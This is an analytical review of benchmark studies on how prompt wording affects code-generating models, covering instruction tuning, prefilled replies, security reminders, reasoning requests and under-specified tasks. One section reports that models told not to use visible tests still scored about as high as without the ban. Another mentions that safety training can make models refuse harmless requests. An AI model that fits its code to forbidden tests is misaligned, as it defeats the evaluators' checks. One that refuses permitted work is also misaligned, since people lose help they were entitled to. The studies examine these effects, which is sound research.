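*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models on tasks that contain code but no request. It calls what a model loses when it is trained to follow instructions the "instruction-tuning tax". The models were four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and three of DeepSeek-Coder, both open families.

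The models were tested on two kinds of task, infilling and completion. In infilling, the model receives the code before and after a gap, separated by special markers, and has to write the missing piece. HumanEval Infilling removes a single line from a solution. SAFIM, a larger benchmark in four programming languages, removes conditions, blocks of code or library calls. In completion, the model continues from a header and a docstring. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by each base model and then by its tuned version.

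| Qwen2.5-Coder | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM (infilling) | BigCodeBench (completion) | ClassEval (completion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 43.37 → 61.94 | 39.61 → 40.23 | 26.20 → 29.60 | 37.87 → 48.73 |
| 7B | 70.95 → 61.86 | 47.95 → 46.35 | 39.74 → 46.50 | 35.85 → 58.33 |
| 14B | 73.28 → 54.89 | 62.89 → 55.31 | 51.80 → 57.50 | 36.11 → 63.63 |
| 32B | 72.99 → 70.28 | 69.70 → 57.38 | 54.60 → 59.90 | 54.79 → 59.59 |

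After tuning, the three larger models got worse at infilling and better at completion. The paper reports relative changes, so the 25% loss it gives for the 14B model on HumanEval Infilling is a fall of 18 percentage points. Chance can't explain the larger differences. On HumanEval Infilling, the tuned 14B model failed 200 problems that the base model had solved and solved only 10 that the base model had failed.

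The DeepSeek results are less reliable. The 33B model's score on SAFIM fell from 64.26% to 11.02%, and the paper's counts of problems lost and gained support that drop. But for the 1.3B model on HumanEval Infilling, the reported fall of 38 points contradicts the counts, which show a net gain, with 48 problems lost and 103 gained.

Chang and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely more on descriptions in ordinary language and less on the surrounding code. That fits the gains in completion, where a docstring describes the missing function. But the researchers also suggest that conversational training may have weakened the models' ability to interpret the gap markers. If so, the missing instruction would explain little of how the models perform when filling gaps.

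The researchers sampled 50 failed outputs at a time and sorted them by type. On HumanEval Infilling, unnecessary code accounted for 10% of the failures of the base Qwen 7B model and 48% of those of the tuned version. For DeepSeek 6.7B, the share rose from 42% to 94% after tuning. An instruction such as "write only the missing line" might have prevented some of these failures, but the researchers did not test one.

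Even a successful test of that kind would only partly answer the original question, because the study changes the model and keeps the input fixed. An experiment on the task instruction would have to send the same tuned model the same header through the same chat template, with and without a one-sentence task instruction, and count how many replies contain no program.

### BigCodeBench's two forms

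BigCodeBench seems to include this comparison already, because each of its 1,140 tasks comes in two forms. In the Complete form, the model continues code from a header and a long docstring, while in the Instruct form it answers a short request in ordinary language.

The Complete and Instruct forms differ in more than the instruction. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) explain in *Artificial or Just Artful?* that the docstring in the Complete form includes parameter types, usage examples and notes, which the Instruct form condenses into something closer to what a person would type. A lower score on Instruct could therefore come from the less detailed task description rather than from the change in instruction. The harness can also run models differently. BigCodeBench's leaderboard marks which models were tested in a chat setting, which by direct completion, and which ran without the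 start of their reply already written.

Chang and colleagues' training experiment shows that the gap between the Complete and Instruct forms depends on the model. They tuned the base Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on two public sets of instructions and answers, first 75,000 examples and then 110,000, and tested it 12 times along the way. During the first stage, the model did better on Complete five of the seven times it was tested. During the second, it did better on Instruct all five times, by 1.0 to 5.4 points.

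On BigCodeBench, the model's Instruct score fell from 36.1% at the first test to 33.3% at the last, while its Complete score fell further, from 38.0% to 27.9%. By the end, the model solved fewer tasks from the fuller description than from the short request, but it had not become better at following requests. Instruction tuning doesn't inevitably cause this decline, since Alibaba's own tuned version of the same model scored 46.50% on Complete, well above the base model's 39.74%.

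### Text that does the work of an instruction

A prompt can steer a model without giving it an instruction. In an early example, *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on an open code model of that name, reports that several of the model's HumanEval programs were effectively empty, with only the Python keyword `pass` or a comment such as "Insert code here". Public code contains many unfinished functions like these, so they are plausible continuations of a bare function header.

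The researchers then put two lines before every problem: a file name, `solutions/solution_1.py`, and a comment introducing "the correct implementation of the code exercise". The score rose from 33.6% to 40.8%, or by about 12 problems. Neither line contains a request, but a file that begins this way is more likely to continue with a finished function than with a placeholder.

The same comment lowered the score of CodeGen-16B-Mono, an older open model, to 28.10% and had almost no effect on StarCoderBase, a close relative of StarCoder. CodeGen got the comment without the file name, which its format doesn't support. The researchers tried a few prefixes on the benchmark itself and reported the one that worked, so the seven-point gain is probably somewhat inflated even for StarCoder.

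With a chat model, the harness can also write the first words of the reply. It places them after the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from them as if it had generated them. A model may respond to a request for code with a refusal or a question, but it is much less likely to do so when its reply already begins by presenting a program.

EvalPlus, the toolkit that accompanies HumanEval+, began the model's answer with "Below is a Python script with a self-contained function", followed by a statement that the function is efficient and passes the tests. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes two ways this can distort a comparison. A reasoning model normally writes out its thinking first, and the opening makes it skip that step, which could lower its score. If safety training has made a model refuse many harmless requests, the opening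 pushes it to produce code instead, which could raise its score.

The researchers suspect that this explains some odd accuracy figures in an earlier paper. They can't be sure, because they removed the opening and reworded the prompt at the same time, so they didn't measure the effect of the opening alone.

*RLEF* used a different opening for the model's reply, repeating the problem's starter code there after the request for a solution. This puts a chat model in nearly the same position as a base model, writing directly after a header and docstring. A benchmark report that quotes the instruction but leaves out such an opening may omit the more influential part of the prompt.

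### A rule against using the tests

Whether models obey an added instruction is easier to study when the instruction forbids something useful. Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared five prompts of this kind on the 148 tasks of BigCodeBench-Hard, a difficult subset of BigCodeBench, in the Instruct form. The baseline prompt contained only the task. Two prompts added either all the tests or about half of them, introduced as the tests "that will be used to evaluate your code". The other two showed the same tests but added the sentence "You must NOT use them to write your code".

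The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Phi-4 | OpenCoder 8B | Ministral 8B | GPT-5 nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task only | 24.3 | 23.6 | 17.6 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| All tests | 50.7 | 54.7 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| All tests, use forbidden | 50.0 | 56.8 | 38.5 | 37.8 | 52.4 |
| Half the tests | 41.2 | 42.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 39.5 |
| Half the tests, use forbidden | 40.5 | 39.9 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 37.8 |

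Showing the models all the tests raised their scores by 20 to 31 points. Forbidding them to use the tests then changed the scores by between −0.7 and +3.2 points, and four of the five models scored slightly higher with the ban than without it. These small differences mean little, because one task is worth 0.7 points and the researchers did not test the pass rates for significance, but the increase of 20 to 31 points is hard to dispute. If the ban had worked, the scores in the third row would be close to those in the first.

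The tests helped so much partly because they contain requirements that the task leaves out. One task requires data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, every model assumed that a local file would be given as an ordinary path. The tests use addresses that begin with `file://`, and the models that saw the tests wrote code to handle them. In another task, the tests require an exact error message. Once a prompt contains such details, it isn't clear what a program that doesn't "use" them should look like. The pass rates show that information from the tests reached the programs, but not that a model understood the ban and decided to break it.

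The ban did change the code some models wrote. Compared with its programs for the task alone, Phi-4 added 29 lines and deleted 10 on average when half the tests were visible. With the ban, it added fewer than 8 lines and deleted about 9. Ben Sghaier and colleagues take this as a sign that Phi-4 followed the instruction better than models whose code hardly changed.

Their line counts suggest a less favorable explanation. Excluding comments, Phi-4's programs averaged 29.71 lines of code without tests and 29.67 with half of them, so most of the roughly 20 extra lines can't have been ordinary code. They may have been comments, or copied test code that the count left out. The ban could have stopped Phi-4 from including this material in its replies but not from writing programs that fit the tests.

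Showing models more tests occasionally hurt their performance. In one task, the program has to raise an exception if part of its input is missing. OpenCoder solved it when half the tests were visible but failed when all were visible, because its program replaced the missing data with an empty dictionary like the one in a test near the end of the full set.

All five models are small, and larger ones may follow the ban more closely. In a prompt experiment, removing unwanted information from the prompt is still safer than telling the model to ignore it.

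### Security reminders

An instruction can have mixed effects even when models follow it, and reminders to write secure code are an example. BaxBench has 392 web server programming tasks, covering 28 scenarios in each of 14 combinations of language and framework. It first checks whether a program works and then attacks it with real exploits. BaxBench reports results for three prompts: one without a reminder, one with a generic reminder to follow security best practices, and one that names the weaknesses the exploits will target. It describes the third prompt as unrealistic because developers rarely know in advance how someone will attack their program.

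*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reproduces the BaxBench leaderboard's October 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 (an older Anthropic model) with extended thinking. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Prompt | Correct | Correct and secure | Correct but not secure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 30.1% |
| Generic reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 18.6% |
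| Specific reminder | 80.9% | 68.6% | 12.2% |

The specific reminder produced the fewest correct programs of the three prompts, but the largest share of programs that were both correct and secure. The generic reminder achieved most of that gain while lowering correctness by only 1.5 points, or 6 of the 392 tasks, compared with 21 tasks for the specific reminder. The 21-task loss is fairly clear if the tasks are independent, but the same 28 scenarios recur in every framework, so a single scenario could account for up to 14 of those tasks.

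Farinha repeated part of the comparison with the same model, using one framework and one program per scenario. This time, 27 of 28 programs were correct with the specific reminder, against 26 without a reminder, and the number that were both correct and secure rose from 17 to 23. These are too few tasks to rule out a loss of correctness like the published one.

He also tested a longer addition, a list of security requirements that an AI agent selected for each task from a manual he had written. Of the programs that worked, 86% withstood the exploits, compared with 65% without a reminder. But only 21 programs worked, down from 26, so the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

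The requirements led to six failures on tasks that the model had solved without them. Two were plain mistakes, such as a validator that rejected every valid expression. In the other four, the program was stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used the password "pass1" to register a user. Another did not start because the benchmark's secret key was too short. A security engineer might prefer these stricter programs, but the benchmark counts them as failures. The rule about invalid inputs in Cheng and Mastropaolo's system prompt could conflict with hidden tests in the same way.

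Farinha found a similar pattern on DualGauge, a benchmark in which a language model judges the test results. When a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.7 received the requirements for 59 Python tasks, the number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46, while the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. Chance could easily explain the functional decline, in which 9 tasks were lost and 4 gained. Farinha built the system that supplies the requirements, and other researchers have not yet repeated the experiment.

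Other benchmarks give different estimates of how much reminders help. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports that security-aware prompts reduced the rate of vulnerable code by 37% for Qwen3-4B and by up to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts were least dependable when the task's explicit requirements conflicted with secure practice, with regression rates as high as 19%.

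*CodeAssay* (2026), by contrast, found no significant change in correctness for any of seven models when it replaced its standard prompt with a security-focused one. The number of warnings from an automatic security scanner didn't change in a consistent direction either. Over 185 tasks, low-severity warnings rose from 0 to 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o's total warnings fell from 24 to 15. The researchers caution that their scanning tools can't establish whether the code became safer. The security prompt also made programs longer, so a simple count of style violations would have made the code look worse mainly because there was more of it.

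## Does asking for reasoning or an explanation help?

A prompt can ask a model to reason before it writes code, to explain the code afterwards, or to return only code. Almost all the research is about asking for reasoning first. In instruction-tuned models with at least 7 billion parameters, this usually raises or lowers the average score by a few points at most. One much smaller model scored 15 points lower when asked to reason first. Models that reason by default have shown no reliable gain from being asked.

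### Why the order matters

Each token that a model writes depends on everything before it. If a model begins its answer to `longest_run` with "An empty list has no runs, so the result is 0," that sentence is part of its input when it writes the function, which makes a check for the empty list more likely. The same sentence can't affect the code if the model writes it after the function.

In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, plans that OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-Sol had written for the same problems. The small model's score on 175 LiveCodeBench problems rose from 24.6% to 50.1%. This shows that a small model can use a good plan, but not that it can write one itself.

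Written reasoning doesn't always determine the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that, on questions outside programming, a simple classifier could predict a model's final answer from its activations (the numbers it computes internally) before the model wrote any reasoning. *Decalage* (2026), a study of models with at most 3 billion parameters, found that their code only partly followed their written reasoning.

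Asking a model to explain its program after writing it could still affect the program, because the request is already in the prompt when the model writes the code. The model might use an algorithm that is easier to describe, or put the explanation first despite the instruction.

When a prompt asks for code only, a model without hidden reasoning can reason only in comments. The private-reasoning rule that Cheng and Mastropaolo tested creates the same problem for such a model. But models often reason anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models for only the final answer to maths and logic questions. On grade-school maths, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and about two thirds of a sample of these long replies contained a reasoning step. Even when the prompt forbade showing any working "under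 any circumstances", a third of the replies were still that long.

Asking for reasoning can seem less helpful than it is if the model also reasons when asked for a direct answer. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition maths with its reasoning mode off. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score by 2.7 points over asking for a direct answer. The gain was 16.0 points when they started the direct answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. They did not test code, but a code-only baseline could have the same flaw if the model reasons in comments or adds prose.

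### "Think Less, Code Better"

*Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper from the ACL computational linguistics conference, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. The researchers asked for reasoning by adding one Python comment above the problem, "# Think step by step before implementing". They used greedy decoding and limited each reply to 512 tokens. They tested the models on HumanEval, 500 beginner-level Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark, and 381 LiveCodeBench problems.

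The table gives pass@1 in percent, first without the comment and then with it. An asterisk marks a significant difference at the 5% level.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B, base | 9.8 → 23.2* | 43.8 → 47.8* | 2.4 → 5.8* |
| Qwen 1.5B, tuned | 64.6 → 49.4* | 50.2 → 46.6* | 14.4 → 11.8 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B, base | 9.1 → 6.7 | 29.8 → 27.6 | not reported |
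| DeepSeek 1.3B, tuned | 67.7 → 65.9 | 46.4 → 45.4 | 7.9 → 6.6 |

The tuned Qwen model solved 25 fewer HumanEval problems with the comment, while its base version solved 22 more. Both differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the paper's 16 comparisons, but the smaller effects on MBPP and LiveCodeBench would not.

Ghoshal and colleagues attribute about 5 points of the loss, or roughly a third, to replies that hit the token limit without a complete code block. With the comment, the tuned Qwen model's replies to HumanEval problems grew from 227 to 339 tokens on average, and the share that hit the limit this way rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of those replies passed.

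The rest of the loss is harder to explain. Even among replies that finished in time, the pass rate fell from 66.7% to 52.3%. (Together these figures imply a total loss of about 18 points instead of 15, so they may come from a separate run.) The researchers suggest that explanatory text competes with the code, but they don't analyze the failed programs. They also don't say which program their harness tested when a reply contained more than one, so some of the loss could come from testing the wrong one.

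Other requests to think first hurt performance less. On the 82 HumanEval problems reserved for a later test, the tuned Qwen model scored 47.6% without a comment, 34.1% with "Think step by step before implementing" and 48.8% with "Plan your solution before coding". The loss may therefore depend on the exact wording.

On the same 82 problems, the base model's score rose from 4.9% to 15.9% with the reasoning comment, but this is weak evidence that reasoning helped. The comment shortened the model's replies from 317 to 253 tokens on average, and a comment asking for type hints raised the score more, to 22.0%. Without a comment, nearly half of the base model's replies reached the token limit before completing a code block, so the comments may mainly have helped it finish. The scores for larger base models also look too low to reflect ability alone. Qwen's 14B base model solved only 15.9% of HumanEval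 without the comment, yet Chang and colleagues found that it solved 51.8% of BigCodeBench, which has harder problems.

The comment lengthened the tuned DeepSeek model's replies by only two tokens on average, so the model apparently wrote no extra reasoning. Its stable scores therefore don't show that reasoning wouldn't help it. Ghoshal and colleagues suspect that Qwen's instruction tuning included more explanatory prose and DeepSeek's more bare code, but they can't check this without the training data.

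The loss disappeared in larger tuned Qwen models. With the comment, the 7B model solved one fewer HumanEval problem and the 14B model solved four more, and neither change was significant. The 15-point loss is a reason to test a prompt before using it on a very small model, but it can't be assumed to apply to larger ones.

Ghoshal and colleagues also built a router that chooses one of 12 prompt styles for each problem, including no comment. It runs the model once on the plain problem, takes the activations from an early layer and feeds them to a small neural network that predicts which styles would lead to a passing program. Routing takes 84 milliseconds, while generating an answer takes about 2.6 seconds. The researchers trained a router for each model on half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

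For the tuned Qwen model on HumanEval, the router scored 53.7%, compared with 34.1% for always asking for step-by-step reasoning. This was the only one of the eight settings where the router scored significantly higher than always asking. The router scored higher than the plain prompt in four settings, lower in three and the same in one.

The router did not beat the best single style in any setting, though the researchers identified that style from the test results, which inflates its score. The router was statistically indistinguishable from the best style in seven settings, which the researchers emphasize, but a test on 82 problems can easily miss a difference of several points. The router also needs labelled problems for training, and a developer who has those could use them to choose one good prompt instead.

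### Larger models

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, added "Let's think step by step" to prompts for six models. These are the average scores over six Python benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Plain prompt | With the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.65 | 43.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 56.79 | 55.05 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 56.89 | 52.33 |
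| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 60.02 | 54.27 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46.48 | 45.74 |
| GPT-5 | 59.84 | 59.14 |

All six averages fell, but the two largest drops, for the 30B and 480B models, look suspicious. With the request, both models scored exactly 85.98% on HumanEval and 14.19% on BigCodeBench, where both had scored 31.76% without it. An extraction failure or a copying error could explain these results more easily than bad reasoning. Without these two benchmarks, the drops shrink to 0.9 and 2.2 points.

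Jin and colleagues read some of the replies and concluded that the models' reasoning often introduced false logic or needless restrictions. But when they repeated the comparison in 12 programming languages, asking for reasoning raised the average across all six models from 71.3% to 72.4%, and the 480B model gained about two points. The effects in the two comparisons were small and in opposite directions, so they give little reason to add the request or to avoid it.

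The paper's much larger gains came when the prompt included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's HumanEval score from 68.3% to 95.7%. Like the plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, the reasoning gave the weaker model help it could not have produced itself.

Wang and colleagues also tested models working from their own plans. Each of 14 models wrote a short numbered plan in one call and the program in another, with any optional thinking mode switched off. Planning raised the score in 11 of 28 comparisons with writing the program directly, and lowered it in the other 17. All the gains were in Qwen models and GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 36.9% to 41.2% on Code2Bench, a gain of about nine problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 65.1% to 56.6% on the other benchmark, LiveCodeBench, a loss of 15 problems.

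The planning prompt may have contributed to the losses. It limited the output to the final plan and banned deliberation, self-correction and alternatives. A model therefore had to commit to an approach without working it out first, and then received that approach as guidance.

### Models that reason by default

Step-by-step prompting became known for its gains on older models. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2024) found that it raised GPT-4o's HumanEval score only from 90.4% to 91.5%. The score of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, rose from 93.9% to 94.1%, which was not significant. OpenAI's restrictions prevented o1-mini from writing out a chain of thought on request, so the researchers supplied one from GPT-4o. The o1-mini result therefore measures the effect of giving o1-mini another model's reasoning rather than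 asking for its own.

GPT-5, which also reasons by default, provides a more direct test. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the request raised its score on three Python benchmarks and lowered it on the other three, and its average score fell by 0.7 points.

Switching a model's reasoning on can help much more than asking for reasoning in a prompt, and it appears to help most on hard problems. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, ran Qwen3-32B five times with its built-in reasoning on and five times with it off. Reasoning raised the average score from 71.1% to 76.5% on HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, but the gain from 68.1% to 69.5% on the corresponding version of MBPP was not significant. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, found that reasoning raised the same model's scores by 25 points on LiveCodeBench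 and by 30 on CodeContests, another set of competition problems.

Adding instructions on top of that helped much less reliably. Twist and colleagues tested four on seven open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Requesting a plan before the solution didn't consistently improve accuracy. The other three instructions were to reason briefly, to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens, and to consider only a few key concerns, such as inputs and edge cases.

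The last of these instructions helped Qwen3-8B finish its answers. The share of replies that used up all 32,000 available tokens before starting the answer fell from 21.4% to 3.6%, while its accuracy stayed similar. But the same instruction and the request for brevity lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, even though that model had rarely run out of tokens. The explicit token limit left its accuracy largely unchanged. These figures are averages over six sets of tasks, two of which ask the model to predict a function's input or output instead of writing a program.

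*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) varied the number of reasoning steps that six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used on 100 BigCodeBench tasks. More steps helped some models on some tasks. Modest cuts often didn't hurt performance on standard tasks but usually did on hard ones.

Researchers may be unable to test the newest models without reasoning to get a baseline. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Prompt experiments on these models can measure only what asking for reasoning or an explanation adds to the reasoning they already do.

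### What a longer reply does to the score

Reasoning before the code can use up the harness's token limit. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) therefore gave its reasoning model 8,192 tokens and its other models 2,048. Even a very large limit may not be enough. In Twist and colleagues' study, NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B used up 32,000 tokens without starting its answer on 27.7% of the simple problems in HumanEval+ and a similar benchmark. Across all seven models, 94% of such replies got stuck repeating the same text. The researchers used greedy decoding, and sampling might change how often this happens.

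A longer reply is also more likely to contain several code blocks. Suppose a model answers `longest_run` with the function, an explanation and a second code block that calls the function on a sample list. In their planning study, Wang and colleagues tested the last code block in each reply, which here would be the sample call. *NovelAPIBench* removes the reasoning and takes the longest Python block that parses, which here would be the function. But if a model first writes a long, slow solution and then a short, correct one, the longest-block rule selects the wrong program.

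Reasoning models add another risk because they draft code in their reasoning, and a harness that doesn't remove the reasoning could test an unfinished draft instead of the answer. In a case from Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 12-line function, and the complete function already appeared in that reasoning, 211 tokens before the end.

### Explanations after the code

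A limited literature search found no experiment on whether asking for an explanation after the code affects whether the code passes its tests. It also found none that removed or forbade an explanation on a large model while keeping everything else the same.

The closest work on text that models write after the code is *Babbling Suppression* (Solovyeva and Castor, 2026), which aims to reduce energy use. It studied ten models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which often kept writing after they had finished a function. Running the tests during generation and stopping the model as soon as its program passed reduced energy use by up to 65%. This could not lower accuracy, because it only cut text after a correct program. The prompts didn't ask for the extra text, so the study doesn't show whether asking a model to explain its code afterwards changes the code it writes.

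Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, tested something closer to a code-only request on a large model. He told Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the minimum code that works and to omit docstrings unless a function's purpose was unclear. In 160 sessions with four system prompts, including an empty one, nearly all the programs worked. However, every session involved writing the same command-line tool for checking data files, and the task was too easy to reveal much difference. The instructions also limited documentation inside the program but not the explanation around it.

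*Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) tests yes/no questions with one prompt that asks for the rationale before the answer and another that asks for it afterwards. The same design could be adapted to code. It would need a third prompt that asks for code only, enough tokens for all three replies, and a marker on the final program so that the harness doesn't run an example instead. If the pass rate differed between code followed by an explanation and code alone, the request must have changed the program, because the model writes the explanation after the code.

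## How much detail does the task description need?

A task description needs enough detail to specify what the program must do. Deleting a requirement that appears nowhere else in the prompt usually lowers scores, for strong models as well as weak ones. Scores fall much less when an example repeats the deleted detail. Adding detail can raise scores on hard problems, but the largest measured gains came from descriptions that also explained how to solve the problem.

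### Three ways to damage a description

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, tested ten models on damaged versions of two benchmarks. In this study, published in April 2026, they had GPT-5-mini rewrite the 164 HumanEval problems and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems in three ways, which produced 3,651 altered problems. They left the tests unchanged. One HumanEval problem asks for a function called `intersperse`:

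| Change | Resulting description |
| --- | --- |
| None | "Insert a number 'delimeter' between every two consecutive elements of input list 'numbers'" |
| One constraint removed | "Insert a number 'delimeter' into the input list 'numbers'" |
| Vaguer wording | "Put a value 'filler' between neighboring entries of the provided sequence", with the function renamed `place_between` |
| Surface errors | The original sentence with misspellings and broken punctuation |

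A second model classified 89% of the deletions on HumanEval and 85% on LiveCodeBench as removing exactly one requirement. Only 61% of the edited LiveCodeBench descriptions read like something a developer might write.

Each model wrote one program per prompt with greedy decoding. The table gives the original pass@1 in percent and the change in percentage points.

| Model | HumanEval | Constraint removed | Vaguer wording | LiveCodeBench | Constraint removed | Vaguer wording |
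| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B | 37.2 | −7.9 | −7.9 | 8.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.6 | −15.3 | −12.2 | 16.3 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.3 | −14.6 | −6.7 | 20.5 | −0.2 | +1.7 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 65.9 | −14.7 | −11.6 | 6.8 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Codestral-22B | 72.6 | −14.1 | −7.4 | 23.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.2 | −9.1 | −6.1 | 13.6 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
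| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72.0 | −10.4 | −3.7 | 20.3 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.4 | −12.2 | −1.3 | 32.0 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.3 | −9.7 | −7.3 | 52.5 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7 | −9.7 | −6.7 | 51.1 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| **Average** | | **−11.8** | **−7.1** | | **−0.9** | **−0.2** |

Surface errors did little on either benchmark. They cost 0.4 points on LiveCodeBench and about 1.1 on HumanEval. (The paper's text gives 1.5 for HumanEval, but its scores for the ten models average to 1.1.)

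The two strongest models each lost 9.7 points on HumanEval when the task description omitted a constraint. GPT-5-mini failed 17 problems that it had solved with the constraint included and solved one that it had failed. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 19 and gained 3, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper labels the OpenAI model GPT-5-mini in one table and GPT-4o-mini in another. This is probably a labelling error, because the problem counts in the second table exactly match the HumanEval scores in the first.

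The loss from vaguer wording is harder to interpret because the edits also renamed functions. When Akli and colleagues reworded the docstring but kept the function name, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3%, slightly above its original score. When they also changed the name, it scored 89.0%. StarCoder2, by contrast, lost 11.0 points from the rewording and only 0.6 more from the renaming.

The paper doesn't explain how the unchanged tests call a renamed function. If the harness sometimes looked for the old name, it would have marked correct programs as failures. The share of GPT-5-mini's HumanEval programs that ran at all fell from 97.6% to 91.5% when the wording was vaguer, and this 6.1-point drop could account for most of the model's 7.3-point loss.

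### Gains and losses that cancel

Average scores on LiveCodeBench changed little, but many individual results changed. With one constraint removed, the ten models together failed 387 problems they had previously solved and solved 294 they had previously failed. Vaguer wording led to 430 new failures and 411 new successes. On HumanEval, new failures far outnumbered new successes, by 240 to 47 with a constraint removed and by 195 to 79 with vaguer wording.

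Akli and colleagues conclude that models cope better with details missing from a prompt when it has several overlapping parts, and that some details in the original prompts mislead models. Both could be true, but the benchmarks also differ greatly in how much room they leave for improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 had failed only seven problems on HumanEval but more than 500 on LiveCodeBench.

The contrast shrinks when gains and losses are counted separately. These figures add up the results of all ten models.

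| After removing one constraint | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newly failed, out of those solved before | 240 of 1,199 (20%) | 387 of about 2,576 (15%) |
| Newly solved, out of those failed before | 47 of 441 (11%) | 294 of about 7,974 (4%) |

After the edit, GPT-5-mini failed 19% of the LiveCodeBench problems it had previously solved, compared with 11% on HumanEval. Its net loss on LiveCodeBench was also statistically significant by McNemar's test, with 105 problems lost and 65 gained. LiveCodeBench scores were therefore resilient partly because gains offset losses, not because the edit had no effect.

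Misleading details may not explain most of the gains, because surface errors such as typos remove no misleading constraint, yet they apparently led to as many new successes as deleting one did. The paper doesn't list gains and losses for these errors, but subtracting the other two kinds of edit from its overall totals leaves 296 gains and 338 losses on LiveCodeBench, which fits the small net change in the scores. Many of the gains and losses across all the edits may come simply from changing the text.

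Akli and colleagues also point to problems on which several models improved. In 27 cases, at least two models newly solved the same problem after a deletion, but about 31 such cases would be expected if each model's gains were scattered at random over the benchmark. Vaguer wording produced 69 such cases, compared with about 58 expected by chance, and borderline problems whose results flip easily in every model could explain the excess. Akli and colleagues highlight 47 of these cases in which no model got worse, but they selected them by their results.

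The researchers read the programs behind some of the gains. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 54 gains after a deletion, they attribute 21 to removing a constraint that had led the model to read the input in the wrong format, and 19 to removing one that had suggested the wrong algorithm. In four cases, they found no link between the deletion and the improvement. They describe the study as exploratory and say controlled experiments would be needed to confirm these causes.

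### The road network

In one of the cases involving a wrong algorithm, the program must find the shortest trip that visits every city on a road network with no loops. The traveler doesn't have to return to the start. A round trip would use each road twice, and a one-way trip saves the distance between its two ends. The shortest trip therefore starts and ends at the two cities that are farthest apart, and its length is twice the total length of the roads minus the distance between those cities.

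In the problem's sample, the roads have a total length of 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. Three roads of lengths 2, 3 and 4 that meet in one city would give these figures. The shortest trip starts at the far end of the 3-road, goes to the shared city, follows the 2-road out and back, and finishes along the 4-road, for a total of 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 11.

With the original prompt, the model subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest path. That gives 2 × 9 − 4 = 14, which doesn't match the sample answer in the prompt. GPT-5-mini's edit deleted the line limiting each road's length to between 1 and 10⁹. With the edited prompt, the model searched for the longest path and solved the problem.

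Akli and colleagues suggest that the large bound, together with a note in the sample that warned of overflow, drew the model's attention to the largest road length. That is possible, but one program per prompt is too few to establish it. A better test would be to generate many programs with and without the line and count how often each version led to the wrong formula.

Unlike the line deleted from `intersperse`, this one limits the size of the inputs but doesn't change the right answer for any network. Python's integers don't overflow, so the program doesn't need the bound to handle long roads. The prompt without the line is "under-specified" only in that it contains less text. Of the 27 problems that at least two models newly solved after a deletion, 20 had lost a limit like this on the range of values or the size of the input.

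### Larger amounts of rewording and typing errors

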